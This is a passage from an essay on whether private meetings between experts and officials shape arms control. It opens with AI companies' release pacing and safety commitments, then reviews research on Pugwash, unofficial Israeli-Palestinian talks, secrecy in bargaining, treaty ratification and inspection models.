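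Both companies have nevertheless kept releasing advanced models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. It also plans to test a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long.

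The shorter wait is easier to defend than it looks, because Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models, and a company that waited three months on its own would lose ground to rivals that did not wait. That risk is also the companies' best argument for a law. But Anthropic decides for itself how much ground to give up, and shareholders now have a direct interest in that decision.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy of showing that a careful company can succeed and so pushing competitors to copy its safety practices. To set that example, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which encourages its competitors to go faster too. Thezvi considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low, so he thinks the gain in safety wouldn't justify the added speed even if every competitor copied them.

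Amodei replies that copying does happen. When recruits tell a rejected employer that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he says, the employer usually becomes more interested in that practice. Altman's September promise to admit evaluators is a public example, since he made it within hours of Anthropic's. That promise was a fairly small concession, however, and no competitor has yet publicly matched the six-week delay in training, which would be a larger one.

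## What studies say about whether such meetings change outcomes

Amodei's evidence that rival companies copy Anthropic's safety practices is largely his own account, and most claims about private diplomacy also rely on accounts from the people involved. Few researchers have compared negotiations with and without private meetings. Most have studied narrower questions, such as participants' attitudes, how secrecy affects bargaining, or what it takes to win a senator's vote.

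### Why a list of successes proves little

A common way to study private meetings is to start with a treaty and look back for the meetings that came before it. This can make meetings look influential when they had no effect. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that governments have held 100 negotiations on dangerous technologies:

| | Treaty | No treaty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meetings beforehand | 36 | 54 | 40 percent |
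| No private meetings | 4 | 6 | 40 percent |

Private meetings preceded nine in ten of the 40 treaties and the same share of the failures, so knowing that a meeting took place does not help predict success. A researcher who looked only at the treaties would miss this.

If only 30 of the 60 failures had followed private meetings, the success rate would be 55 percent with meetings and 12 percent without. Even then, the meetings might not explain the difference, because governments tend to allow them when they already want a deal. The comparison can also understate the effect of meetings, because organisers often choose bitter conflicts in which any method would usually fail.

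Studying successes can still be useful. A foundation that pays for 20 dialogues and expects 19 to achieve nothing will want to know how much the other one might achieve. A good history of one success can help the foundation estimate that, but not whether to expect one success in 20 or one in 200.

### The review of Pugwash

Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, surveyed research on the Pugwash conferences for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the work because it wanted to know what private donors had achieved. Karnofsky (2019) summarised the findings for the foundation in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* and thought there was a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had moved governments towards cooperation and disarmament.

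It had also been cheap. In 1963 the American branch estimated that it needed $50,000, or roughly $500,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it made do with about half that.

The historians in the review connect Pugwash mainly with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and the review cites people close to both negotiations who credited the conferences. Gorbachev also told Pugwash co-founder Joseph Rotblat that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. These witnesses were in a position to know, but the historians' agreement adds little if several of them rely on the same testimony. The claim about 1963 is especially doubtful, since the test ban left out the black boxes that Pugwash had promoted.

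Karnofsky said he had read a literature review, not a detailed case study. He also suggested that donors should not expect similar bargains today, because he found it hard to imagine a conference of leading scientists struggling to raise $500,000.

In a review, Rubinson notes that Pugwash's influence is hard to establish because its conferences are private, its structure is complicated and it has no institutional archive. Accounts by or about people close to Pugwash provide some of the missing information. Kraft and colleagues list several, including two histories by Rotblat.

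### What evaluators have measured

In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) examined how organisers of unofficial meetings between Israelis and Palestinians expected them to affect people who had not attended. To avoid studying only famous successes, they listed 79 projects that held such meetings between 1992 and 2004. They also interviewed 19 practitioners and held two workshops with others.

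The organisers had many theories about how ideas pass from unofficial meetings into politics, but nobody had yet validated them. Most organisers also planned little for this step. Çuhadar and Dayton did not measure whether each project changed the official talks, so their results don't show that the projects failed.

Their figures also suggest that unofficial meetings depend on official diplomacy. They counted 28 projects aimed at producing ideas for an agreement during the years of official talks after Oslo, but only nine after the talks collapsed and violence returned in 2000. Because the first period was longer, the yearly rate fell less sharply, from about four projects to about two. Projects aimed at building relationships did not decline. If a study finds that unofficial proposals and official progress occur together, the progress may therefore have led to the proposals rather than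 the reverse.

Other research reviewed by Çuhadar and Dayton is more encouraging. Ronald Fisher compared nine violent conflicts in which outsiders had run unofficial workshops and found that the workshops often helped the wider peace effort. But all nine conflicts had workshops, so he could not show what would have happened without them. Çuhadar and Dayton count Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 work among the more systematic studies of unofficial talks. Some of the studies in that group found that Israeli-Palestinian meetings had affected official negotiations, mostly by helping the process along and less often by shaping the terms.

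The best evidence that a meeting can change its participants comes from Sri Lanka, during the civil war between the government and Tamil separatists. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, studied a four-day workshop for people from different ethnic groups. A year later, participants showed more empathy towards the other group than people in two control groups did. They also gave more money to help poor children from the other group, which is better evidence than questionnaire answers because it meant giving up something of their own.

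The four-day workshop was not meant to produce an agreement, and it can't be blamed for the war ending in 2009 with a military victory for the government. But the case shows that attitudes can change lastingly without a change in policy. A later randomised experiment in Sri Lanka, reported by USIP, found that reconciliation work might do little in the short term to prevent mass atrocities. USIP thought the work could reduce the risk over a longer period, which is much harder to test.

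### Open and closed doors

Secrecy makes meetings hard to study, but it may also help them succeed. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage used a mathematical model to compare public and private bargaining. In the model, a representative negotiates for a public that isn't sure whether he shares its aims. If the public can watch, he has a reason to show loyalty by taking a harder line than he thinks wise, which makes the talks more likely to break down.

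In an invented example, a negotiator can make a moderate offer that is worth 6 to her country and that the other side is certain to accept. She can also make a tough demand that has a 50% chance of success and is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The demand is worth 5 on average, so in private she makes the moderate offer. In public, making the demand also improves her reputation at home, which is worth another 2 to her. The demand is now worth 7, so she makes it, and half the time her country gets no deal.

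Closed doors could also let a negotiator who secretly favoured the other side accept a poor deal and claim that nothing better was available. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents an earlier model with a different reason for posturing. In that model, the public is unsure how skilled its negotiators are at reading their opponents, and the less skilled ones bargain more aggressively in public to hide their lack of skill.

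Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, studied 30 years of meetings in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate. As the formal meetings became more open, ministers made much more use of informal breaks, especially lunch, when nobody took minutes, and often used them to discuss controversial subjects. This pattern was related both to the transparency reforms and to ministers' fear of a hostile reaction at home. The study suggests that ministers wanted privacy, but it doesn't show that talking privately led to better agreements.

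Private bargains can also hurt people excluded from them. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman let participants choose between public and private messages. When participants had to compete for a share, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all messages public, participants competed less and divided the money more equally. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* finds a similar risk in trade disputes, where private talks make a settlement more likely but also let two governments make a deal that disadvantages others. Countries that first saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the superpowers had drafted it made much the same complaint.

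None of these studies covers arms control, where the stakes are higher and the negotiators have more to hide. The studies make it plausible that privacy helps people reach a deal, but they also give outsiders good reason to ask who was made worse off by it.

### The price of a hawk's vote

Negotiators who agree in private still need support at home, and hawkish presidents seem to get it more cheaply. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz model a president, a senator with the deciding vote, and a well-informed senator who might endorse the treaty. The president and the endorser know whether the other country will keep its promises, but the deciding senator does not. Each person judges an outcome by

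U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where *m* is the share of national resources spent on the military, *f* is the foreign country's share, and *g* measures how hawkish the person is. The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the benefit of military strength relative to the other country.

Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut this to 0.1. If both comply, everyone in the model gains 0.1. If the other country cheats and stays at 0.2, the change is 0.1 − *g*/6. A dovish president with *g* = 0.3 would still gain 0.05, so he would sign even if he expected the other side to cheat. A hawk with *g* = 1.2 would lose 0.1, so he would refuse if he expected cheating. The deciding senator can therefore learn something about whether the other side is likely to comply from a hawk's signature, but very little from a dove's.

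A dovish president can get around this by winning the endorsement of a hawkish expert in the Senate, usually in return for more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators may trust the endorsement even if they know about the deal, because a sufficiently hawkish colleague would demand much more in return for supporting a bad treaty.

Kreps and her colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had little trouble winning ratification. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter was close to a similar bargain over the second SALT treaty, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union seem more dangerous, and the concessions needed to win approval became too great. The pattern fits the model, but it rests on only four American cases, and the crises might have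 blocked Carter's treaty even if a hawk had signed it.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* finds in survey experiments that hawks have a clear advantage with the public when they approach a rival country, whether or not the effort succeeds. Voters trust a hawk's peace offer more, and they often come to see the hawk as a moderate. It is uncertain how much this advantage matters to senators. Just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans surveyed by Pew said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

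The practical lesson for organisers of private meetings is to bring in respected hawks early and find out what they want. But *The Ratification Premium* warns that giving hawks what they want can mean more weapons outside a treaty, which may partly offset the cuts it requires. Seaborg made a similar point about Kennedy's promises in 1963.

### When inspections rule out a deal

A coalition at home may not help if neither country can accept the inspections that the other needs. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason countries so seldom limit their weapons. They model two countries, one that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the lower value of future rewards, the first country will keep its promise as long as

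[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs *k*. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished. *S* is the largest reward the other country could offer for compliance, which the cheat loses if its effort succeeds or is detected.

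With invented numbers again, let λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1. The right-hand side is 7 and the left-hand side is 2 + 8τ, so τ must be at least 0.625, meaning that at least 62.5 percent of attempts must be caught. If satellites and spies would catch only 40 percent, the countries need inspectors as well. But suppose any inspections that catch more than 50 percent would also reveal so much about the first country's defences that the second would do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the deal. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both countries, however well their negotiators get on.

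The model implies that if inspectors could learn nothing of military value except whether a country was complying, the two countries could always make a deal, even if cheating were very tempting. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control fails, since enough inspection can take the place of trust.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three groups of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose its weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that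 each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspectors only when they thought the risk was fairly low.

The theory explains a good deal with few assumptions. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

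Coe and Vaynman also attribute domestic opposition largely to the inspection problem. In their view, each country refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. That explanation fits 1946 better than 1963, when the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing underground however well anyone could detect the tests. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

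If Coe and Vaynman are right, private meetings can still matter, but mostly by changing what inspections require. Experts might find a sensor that detects cheating without revealing other secrets, or rules such as the chemical treaty's managed access. They might also change what governments do by correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks. In 1959, for example, seismologists thought underground tests were much harder to identify than they were.

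Technology with both civilian and military uses is harder to limit, because governments want to restrict the weapon without losing the civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product.

### A signed treaty is not yet a result

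Even if a meeting led to a treaty, the treaty might not achieve its purpose. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of whether treaties do. Steven Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

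Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. For other treaties, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could change that seemed likely to improve results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to include enforcement mechanisms.

The result is a good reason not to judge treaties by how many countries sign them, but it is weaker evidence about any particular weapons treaty. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and those that researchers have measured may not be typical. An arms race that never happened is also harder to measure than a rise in trade. Whatever the average treaty has achieved, the conventions on chemical weapons and landmines have clearly led to the destruction of large stockpiles.

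Following the advice about enforcement could also prevent a treaty, because some governments will refuse to sign one with strong penalties. A study of existing treaties cannot capture this effect. Baruch insisted in 1946 that punishment be certain, and he got no treaty.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through social pressure and shared norms more than through slower legal processes. The researchers compared treaties, not meetings, and norms among governments may have little to do with what 20 experts agree in private. The finding may still encourage people who organise private meetings, since they also hope to create shared norms.

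### Which pathways have measured support

The idea with the strongest measured support is that a meeting can change its participants, and that support comes from the workshop in Sri Lanka. But the researchers measured empathy between ethnic groups, which is not the same as a physicist changing his mind about missile defence. Research on ratification supports the idea that a leader can build a winning coalition through private deals, but it does not show that an unofficial meeting can do so.

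The claim that participants learn what the other side would really accept rests mostly on theory. Privacy seems to make people more willing to compromise, but researchers in these studies did not check whether what participants said about their governments was accurate. Researchers have documented many meetings where participants tried to write proposals for officials, but they have not confirmed the theories of how those proposals reach policy. None of these studies measured whether meetings produce better negotiators years later.

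Organisers could test some of this fairly cheaply. When a dialogue has more qualified young applicants than places, organisers could choose participants by lottery and compare the careers of those accepted and those turned away ten years later. They could also ask officials for their views before and after a meeting, and do the same with similar officials who received no briefing. Neither method would have worked for a secret channel like Kissinger and Dobrynin's.
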